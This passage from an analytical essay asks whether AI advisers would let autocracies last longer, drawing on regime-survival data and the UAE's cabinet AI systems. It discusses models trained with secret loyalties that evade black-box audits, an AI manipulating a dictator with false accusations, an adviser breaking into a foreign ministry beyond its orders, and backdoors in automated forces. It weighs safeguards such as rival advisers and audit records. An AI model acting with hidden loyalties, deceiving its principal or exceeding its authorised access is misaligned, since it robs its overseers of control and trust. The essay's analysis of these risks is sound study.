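Auditors might miss a hidden loyalty because their own AI is weaker than the developer's, or because the developer does not show them the training data or the model's internals. Forethought adds that detection methods will improve too, so it does not claim that a hidden loyalty will necessarily go undetected.

Later research gives the worry some support. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained test models to be secretly loyal to one politician. Auditors who could only examine the models from outside usually missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data worked better. The test models were far smaller than today's leading systems, and a ruler would presumably pay for a more thorough audit than most buyers do. But a ruler who buys a foreign model may never see its training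 data.

An adviser secretly loyal to someone other than the ruler could do a lot of harm without looking incompetent. Forethought says such systems could give a rival misleading strategic advice, or deliberately perform worse for everyone except the person they serve. If the bias affected only one subject, the ruler's routine checks of the adviser's answers on oil prices and harvests would find nothing wrong. He could still discover it by accident, for instance if a plot the adviser had dismissed came to light another way.

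### The United Arab Emirates' cabinet adviser

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, already has AI advisers in its government. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that from January 2026 a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would be an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*). The system has been on the federal boards since then, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*.

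On 2 September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor", which may or may not be the same system. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026), from the state news agency, describes 32 specialised AI advisers that estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal before the cabinet, compare the proposal with practice abroad and make recommendations. The cabinet also approved a system that uses AI to help issue its decisions.

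These official descriptions do not name the company whose model the advisers use or the people who can change the advisers' instructions. The political supervision is clearer, since Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, chairs a ministerial council that oversees the spread of AI through the federal government (WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026)).

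WAM also reports that the recommendations come from "an approved set of inputs and sources". This is a sensible precaution against false or hostile material, but it gives power to whoever approves the set. If an official left out a critical foreign audit, the ministers might never learn of it. Sultan AlRaeesi, an Emirati expert on AI policy, welcomed the system but said that its growing role called for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability (WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026)).

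In November the UAE cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run AI agents, with a single gateway for access (WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026)). A single gateway makes it easier to keep intruders out, but it also lets the people who run it see everything that passes through. The government calls the platform sovereign, but its first 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026).

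The emirate of Abu Dhabi will run its system for checking permits and certificates against regulations on OpenAI's GPT models, using computers in the UAE (The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026)). Keeping the computers in the country helps to protect the data, but it gives the government no information about how OpenAI trained the models.

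A government that runs its adviser on imported chips also has to keep the exporting country satisfied, whoever writes the adviser's instructions. The Abu Dhabi company G42 is piloting a system that gives American partners a real-time view of American-made AI chips in the UAE, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The system does not necessarily let those partners read a minister's questions.

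None of this is evidence that anyone has captured the Emirati systems, and Emirati leaders presumably know much more about them than they have published. Most autocracies would face a similar choice between buying the best models from abroad, which means trusting the supplier, and building weaker ones at home, which means trusting a small group of their own engineers.

### Harari's puppet

Harari suggested in 2018 that AI might favour dictatorships, but his book *Nexus* (2024) gave rulers a reason to be wary of it. He recalls how the Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri, let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control the information that reached him, and became Sejanus's puppet.

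In Harari's modern version, a security AI wakes a dictator in the night to warn him that his defence minister is about to assassinate him. If he ignores a true warning, he will die. If he believes the AI and has the minister killed, it can get rid of anyone who might challenge it by accusing them. Harari argues that an AI could take power more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy because it would have to manipulate only one person. An AI that deceived an American president would still have to deal with Congress, the courts, the state governors and the press.

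Harari's scenario is an AI that escapes human control, which the question rules out by assuming obedience. But his argument applies equally if the AI obeys its operators instead of the dictator. They could use it to accuse the defence minister, and the dictator would face the same two bad choices.

The end of Tiberius's story also suggests a defence. He had Sejanus executed in AD 31. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia had sent him a letter exposing a plot, carried by a trusted slave. If that is true, one channel that Sejanus did not control was enough to cause his downfall. For the same protection, a modern ruler would need to read some of his letters himself, because an AI that summarised all his correspondence could leave out a warning like Antonia's.

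A captured adviser might not harm the country. Franco's technocrat López Rodó lobbied for a successor who later helped to end the dictatorship. Operators could similarly bias an AI adviser towards recommending village clinics that the ruler would not otherwise have built, which would reduce the autocracy's competence disadvantage. But the people with the strongest reasons to capture an adviser would probably be those who wanted contracts or power, and the public could not vote them out either.

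### An adviser that exceeds its instructions

Even an AI that nobody has captured may fail to obey the ruler. Forethought considers a case in which people seize power with an AI that only appears to share their aims. They might succeed for a while, until the AI takes power for itself. A ruler with such an adviser would face the same danger as Harari's dictator, even if all his operators were loyal.

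An adviser might also try to carry out its task by means nobody had authorised. For example, if a ruler asked whether a neighbouring country was preparing for war, the AI might break into that country's defence ministry to find out. If the neighbour discovered this, it would blame the ruler.

Greater capability would not necessarily prevent this. A more capable AI would better understand that the ruler might object, but it would also find more ways to complete the task and could hide its actions more easily.

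An adviser that could only answer questions could not break into anything, but it would depend on officials for its facts, as Khrushchev did. To check their reports, it would need access to databases, cameras and other computers, and each would give it more ways to exceed its orders. A ruler may therefore have to accept less certainty that the adviser will obey in order to get better information.

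Developers may learn to prevent such behaviour, and public reports of failures help them do so. In an autocracy, engineers whose AI had broken into a foreign ministry might fear for their careers or freedom. They would be tempted to hide the break-in for the same reason that officials in Ryazan hid their meat shortfall.

### Rival advisers, records and AI auditors

A ruler could have separate teams build two advisers and compare their answers. If each has a 10% chance of capture, independently of the other, the chance that both are captured is 1%. But there is an 18% chance that exactly one is, and when the two disagree about a general's loyalty, the ruler does not know which to believe. With three advisers, the chance that two or more are captured is 2.8%, and even then their captors may want different things.

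Forethought similarly recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In a small country, though, the teams building the advisers may all come from the same university department. They would also have a reason to accuse one another's advisers of treason to win a larger budget. And if the ruler were too busy to compare the advisers' answers himself, whoever did it for him could decide which disagreements he heard about.

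Records of an AI's sources can also help. Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which the crown prince chairs, now uses an AI system whose outputs users can trace to the source documents, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). This makes it harder for the AI to rely on an invented fact, but it does not show which documents the AI never received. The Chinese propaganda department that withheld complaints from its province misled its superiors by omission, without forging anything.

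A record of every change to the adviser's instructions would be more useful against the kind of tampering xAI described, because it would show who made each change and when. The people keeping the record could alter it, so the ruler would want several agencies to hold copies. If the copies also included his conversations with the adviser, all those agencies would know what he had asked.

Another AI could audit the adviser. It could read all the records and ask the adviser thousands of questions, far more than a human inspector could. But if the same company built both, they might share a secret loyalty. An older and simpler model might be easier to trust but more likely to miss something. Each auditor also needs checking, so eventually the ruler has to trust a person or do some checking himself.

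A ruler could do a little to detect a captured adviser by having people he trusts investigate a random sample of its answers. If 1% of its answers to him are false, checking 20 gives him an 18% chance of finding at least one false answer, and checking 200 gives him an 87% chance. This would work well for cattle and roads, which investigators can go and count, but badly for a general's intentions, which they can't. The adviser's captors would also have the most to gain from lying about those intentions.

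Democracies face the same problem, since a prime minister may also rely on a system that a few companies control. But opposition parties, courts and newspapers can consult other systems and publish the differences, and engineers who suspect tampering can usually speak up with less fear than in an autocracy. Several of Forethought's remedies depend on such people. It recommends that developers share their most powerful systems with several independent groups and that legislatures have enough technical expertise to oversee the companies.

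An autocrat could copy some of this by giving his party or his army the same adviser and the right to inspect it. They might then catch operators deceiving him, but they could also use the adviser against him. A personalist ruler would find that risk especially hard to accept, so he would probably depend more on his operators than the leaders of an institutionalised autocracy would.

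## What better advice would mean for how long an autocracy lasts

Autocrats have good reason to watch the people around them, whether generals or the engineers who run an AI adviser. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik studied dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them were removed or forced to leave. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The count leaves out rulers who died naturally or left through elections or hereditary succession. Svolik counts any forced removal by insiders as a coup, even if no soldiers take part, so the 205 include Khrushchev.

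Svolik's categories record only who removed a dictator, so these figures do not show that incompetence ended the dictators' careers. Some insiders act because the ruler is ruining the country, and others because they want his job. The figures also cover decades in which soldiers ruled many more countries than they do now. According to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% when the essay appeared, and this decline helped to reduce the share of autocrats who lost power to coups.

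A regime often survives its ruler. After Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, replaced him and the same group went on governing. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, followed 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. The median regime lasted 14 years, while rulers lasted about seven on average. The median for military and personalist regimes was only eight years.

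These lifespans depend on what counts as a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, count smaller changes as the start of a new regime, and find 925 regimes of all kinds where Geddes and colleagues find 487. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the Pahlavi shahs as a single regime from 1925 to 1979, while Djuve, Knutsen and Wig divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953.

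### Survival without competence

Mobutu ruled Zaire for more than 31 years while its people became much poorer. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, even through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe survived the hyperinflation of 2008 and stayed in power until 2017, when the army forced him out after he dismissed his vice-president. Park Chung-hee managed South Korea's economy well but was assassinated by his own intelligence chief, and Taiwan's dictatorship gave way to democracy after decades of rapid growth.

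Across many countries, though, poor performance does seem to shorten a regime's life. Djuve and colleagues studied more than 1,900 regimes since 1789 and found that low income and slow or negative growth predict breakdown, most clearly between the First World War and the years just after the Cold War. A well-known earlier study had concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues point out that in its data, a dictatorship ended only when the country became democratic, so the study missed every crisis in which one dictatorship replaced another.

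Some of the association between slumps and regime collapse may arise because investors who expect a coup invest less, which slows the economy. But if slumps do bring regimes down, an adviser would prolong a regime mainly by preventing crises. An extra half a percentage point of growth in ordinary years would probably matter less.

### Which dangers AI could remove

Automation offers a ruler the most help against coups. Better advice can help him detect a plot, but he still needs armed men to stop it, and they may be the plotters. In an interview with Tom Davidson of Forethought on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin remarked that even a ruler who seems to control a whole country cannot collect the taxes or hold the guns himself. Svolik argues that soldiers strong enough to crush the opposition are also strong enough to threaten the ruler, and can demand money and influence in return for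 their help. Replacing them with obedient machines would free the ruler from those demands.

The most powerful personal rulers, whom Svolik calls established autocrats, would gain less from better advice because they have already dealt with their rivals. They usually lose power in ways that have little to do with their allies. A foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein and an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, while Stalin died of a stroke.

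Popular revolts and coups are harder to separate than Svolik's categories suggest. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue in *Going, going, gone* that protests threaten a leader directly, because people stop complying, and indirectly, because his allies become more likely to desert him. In Romania, Ceauşescu's security forces fired on protesters, but the army refused to continue once the protests had spread across the country. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had taken power from his predecessor in 1987, kept his army small and poorly equipped so that it could not do the same to him. In January 2011 he fled from protests, and soldiers and officials who had supported him helped move the country towards democracy. With automated forces, he could have protected himself from protesters without keeping an army strong enough to overthrow him.

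Advice alone is less reliable against revolt. Early in 2011, Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, expected the Arab uprisings to spread and tried to prevent unrest by freezing electricity prices, increasing heating subsidies and raising public salaries. Mass protests still broke out in March. His regime survived them through great violence and foreign help, then collapsed in December 2024 when its army failed to stop a rebel advance. The kind of police AI that seems to have reduced unrest in China might have helped him more than a better forecast.

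Foreign powers rarely remove dictators, but defeat in war can turn a regime's own supporters against it, as happened to Argentina's junta after the Falklands. A candid adviser could talk a ruler out of such a war, but a ruler who fears what will happen to him if he loses power has a reason to risk one. Geddes and colleagues report that 69% of personalist rulers face exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% of rulers in dominant-party regimes, and cite research linking this fear to decisions to start wars. An adviser that made a ruler safer at home might therefore make him less willing to start wars, though neither advice nor automated forces would protect him from a neighbour with better machines.

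Economic decline threatens an autocracy mostly by making coups and revolts more likely. Better policy can do more about this danger than about any other, although the ruler also has to judge the politics correctly. Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of *How Dictatorships Work*, attributes the Soviet collapse partly to economic decay and partly to the elite's misunderstanding of what reform would do. An adviser might have predicted the effects of reform. But a ruler with automated forces could also neglect the economy, since he would not need to pay soldiers or persuade them to shoot at hungry crowds.

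A ruler's death is the hardest threat to guard against. Hafez al-Assad spent years preparing his eldest son, Basil, to succeed him in Syria, but Basil died in a car accident in 1994. Hafez then recalled Bashar, who was training as an eye doctor in London, and removed potential challengers in the years he had left. An AI could help plan a succession, but an AI that obeys only one man creates a new problem when he dies, because someone must inherit control of it. If he had automated the army, whoever got to the controls first might take over the country.

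Rulers also sometimes give up power by agreement, and AI could make this rarer. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, force ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes that fell. They note that personalist rulers have good reason to refuse negotiations if they think they can stay in power, and having a capable AI adviser and loyal machines would make them more likely to think so. Fewer negotiated exits could mean fewer transitions to democracy. Nearly three-quarters of regimes that ended without coercion gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those that ended by force, though other differences between the countries may explain part of this gap.

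AI might also change a regime's structure. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that concentrating power in one person makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led regimes end sooner. A ruler who discarded his party because he thought AI had made it unnecessary could therefore shorten his regime's life.

### From yearly risk to expected lifespan

If a regime has the same chance h of falling every year, its median life in years is:

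ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h)

If an autocracy has a 5% risk of falling each year, its median lifespan is about 14 years, close to the median that Geddes and colleagues found. An adviser that removed four-fifths of that risk, leaving 1%, would raise the median to about 69 years, roughly five times as long.

How much of the risk AI could remove depends on what causes it. The next table divides an invented 5% risk among the possible causes, counting each fall under only one cause so that the risks add up to the total. Economic decline has no row because it acts through the other causes.

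| Cause of the regime's fall | Without AI | With a good adviser | With the adviser and automated forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Popular revolt | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Defeat by another state | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Struggle over the succession | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Agreement to give up power | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Total yearly risk | 5.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median life | 14 years | 19 years | 38 years |

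With these numbers, advice adds about five years to the regime's median life, and automated forces add much more. But even if coups and revolts became impossible, the other three risks would still total 1.5% a year, for a median life of 46 years. The median would reach 69 years only if AI also made successions safer or the ruler less willing to leave.

Estimates of how long a regime will last also become much less certain as its total yearly risk of falling decreases. If the risk is estimated at 5% but is really 6%, the median life drops from about 14 years to 11. If it is estimated at 1% but is really 2%, the median drops from 69 years to 34. A forecast that a regime with AI will last for generations therefore depends on estimating small risks accurately, including some that no regime has yet faced. Real risks also change from year to year, and losing a single war can affect a regime's survival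 more than decades of calm.

### Competition with democracies

How long an autocracy lasts also depends on its rivals. If it governs much worse than the democracies around it, it may lose wars to them, or its own elite may decide to copy them. Ending the competence disadvantage would remove that pressure. In the conference paper *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) argues that democracies have lasted because of an "evolutionary advantage" in growth, war and decision-making. He thinks their better handling of information is the part of that advantage most likely to disappear.

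For that claim he relies mainly on Harari's 2018 argument that AI favours central data processing, but central processing does not help if the data are forged. His account of war suggests another limit to what AI advice could do. Democracies have won an unusually large share of their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully. Opponents of a war can object in public, and leaders who lose one may lose the next election. An AI adviser could raise the same objections with an autocrat, but it could not make the autocrat answer to voters for a defeat.

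von Knebel himself considers the automation of work, and the inequality that may follow, a greater danger to democracy than better-informed autocrats. On this view, elites shared power partly because they needed ordinary people. Governments that wanted mass armies offered the vote in return, and many European suffrage laws date from around major wars. Industrialists needed educated workers. If machines did the fighting and the work, elites would have less reason to share power, however good or bad the advice they received. An adviser that left armies and factories in human hands would not have this effect.

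History gives only weak support to the competition argument. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only about two hundred. For most of that time, a badly run autocracy could lose only to another autocracy. Even between 1946 and 2010, more than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down were replaced by new autocracies. Bad government may weaken a dictatorship, but something else, such as a successful democratic neighbour, has to make democracy the replacement. If democratic neighbours also used AI to govern better, they might remain just as attractive to copy.

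### Whether a regime's aims could become permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can, would make it technically possible to keep an institution pursuing the same aims for millions of years or longer. They do not claim that anyone will do this.

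Past regimes changed course because rulers died, heirs wanted different things and officials reinterpreted the founder's writings. A computer can store many identical copies of a detailed set of aims and repair any that become corrupted. The regime could also preserve an AI that understood the aims, ask it how they applied to new circumstances, and restore it from the original if its views began to drift. Loyal AI workers and soldiers would carry out the regime's decisions. Protecting this arrangement from outsiders would still require either one dominant power or an agreement among the strongest powers.

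Preserving a ruler's aims after his death is very different from advising him while he is alive. If an AI adviser obeyed his successors, they could change his aims, as Deng changed Mao's. A ruler who wanted his aims to be permanent would therefore have to build an AI willing to defy a future head of state, and he might worry that it would defy him first.

The forum essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls an artificial superintelligence could defeat any opposition, including an army. It allows for exceptions if AI improves slowly and many people control it at each stage, or if the AI itself protects democracy. Commenters reply that a government would probably notice and take over such a project before it succeeded, and that several superintelligences might exist at once. If several did exist, a small autocracy could face a larger country with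 a stronger AI, and it would then last only as long as that country allowed.

### New ways to fall

Dependence on AI could also make autocracies more fragile. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI will introduce new vulnerabilities into armed forces and could make coups possible where they have not happened before. Coup plotters ordinarily have to win over many officers, any of whom might report them. If the army is automated, they might need only a backdoor in its control system, and the few people able to gain control of the ruler's AI adviser might also be able to install that backdoor.

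In Davidson's example, the head of a leading AI company who secretly diverted 1% of its computing power could have the equivalent of a million very capable people working out how to seize power. He is thinking mainly of democracies, but an official who ran a dictator's data centres might be able to do something similar on a smaller scale.

If such a takeover had a 2% chance of happening each year, the total annual risk in the last column of the table would rise from 1.8% to 3.8%, and the median life would fall from 38 years to 18. The regime would then be slightly less durable than one that had the adviser but kept its human soldiers.

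Records of which regimes fall would only slowly show which view is right. If ten autocracies automated their forces, the chance that none would fall in the next five years is 61% if each has a 1% yearly risk of falling, and 8% if the yearly risk is 5%. Seeing none fall would therefore be useful evidence of a lower risk, but those ten might have been the most stable to begin with. It would also help to know who plotted any attempted coups. If officers stopped plotting and technicians began to at about the same rate, automation would have changed who threatens the regime without reducing the threat.

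Security tests could provide earlier evidence. A government could ask a team to try to take over an automated unit and record how many insiders it needed, how long it took and whether human commanders could regain control. If two engineers could take over the unit in an afternoon, the ruler would be safer relying on his generals. An autocracy would have strong reasons to keep such a result secret, so the first public evidence may come from tests in the armies of democracies.
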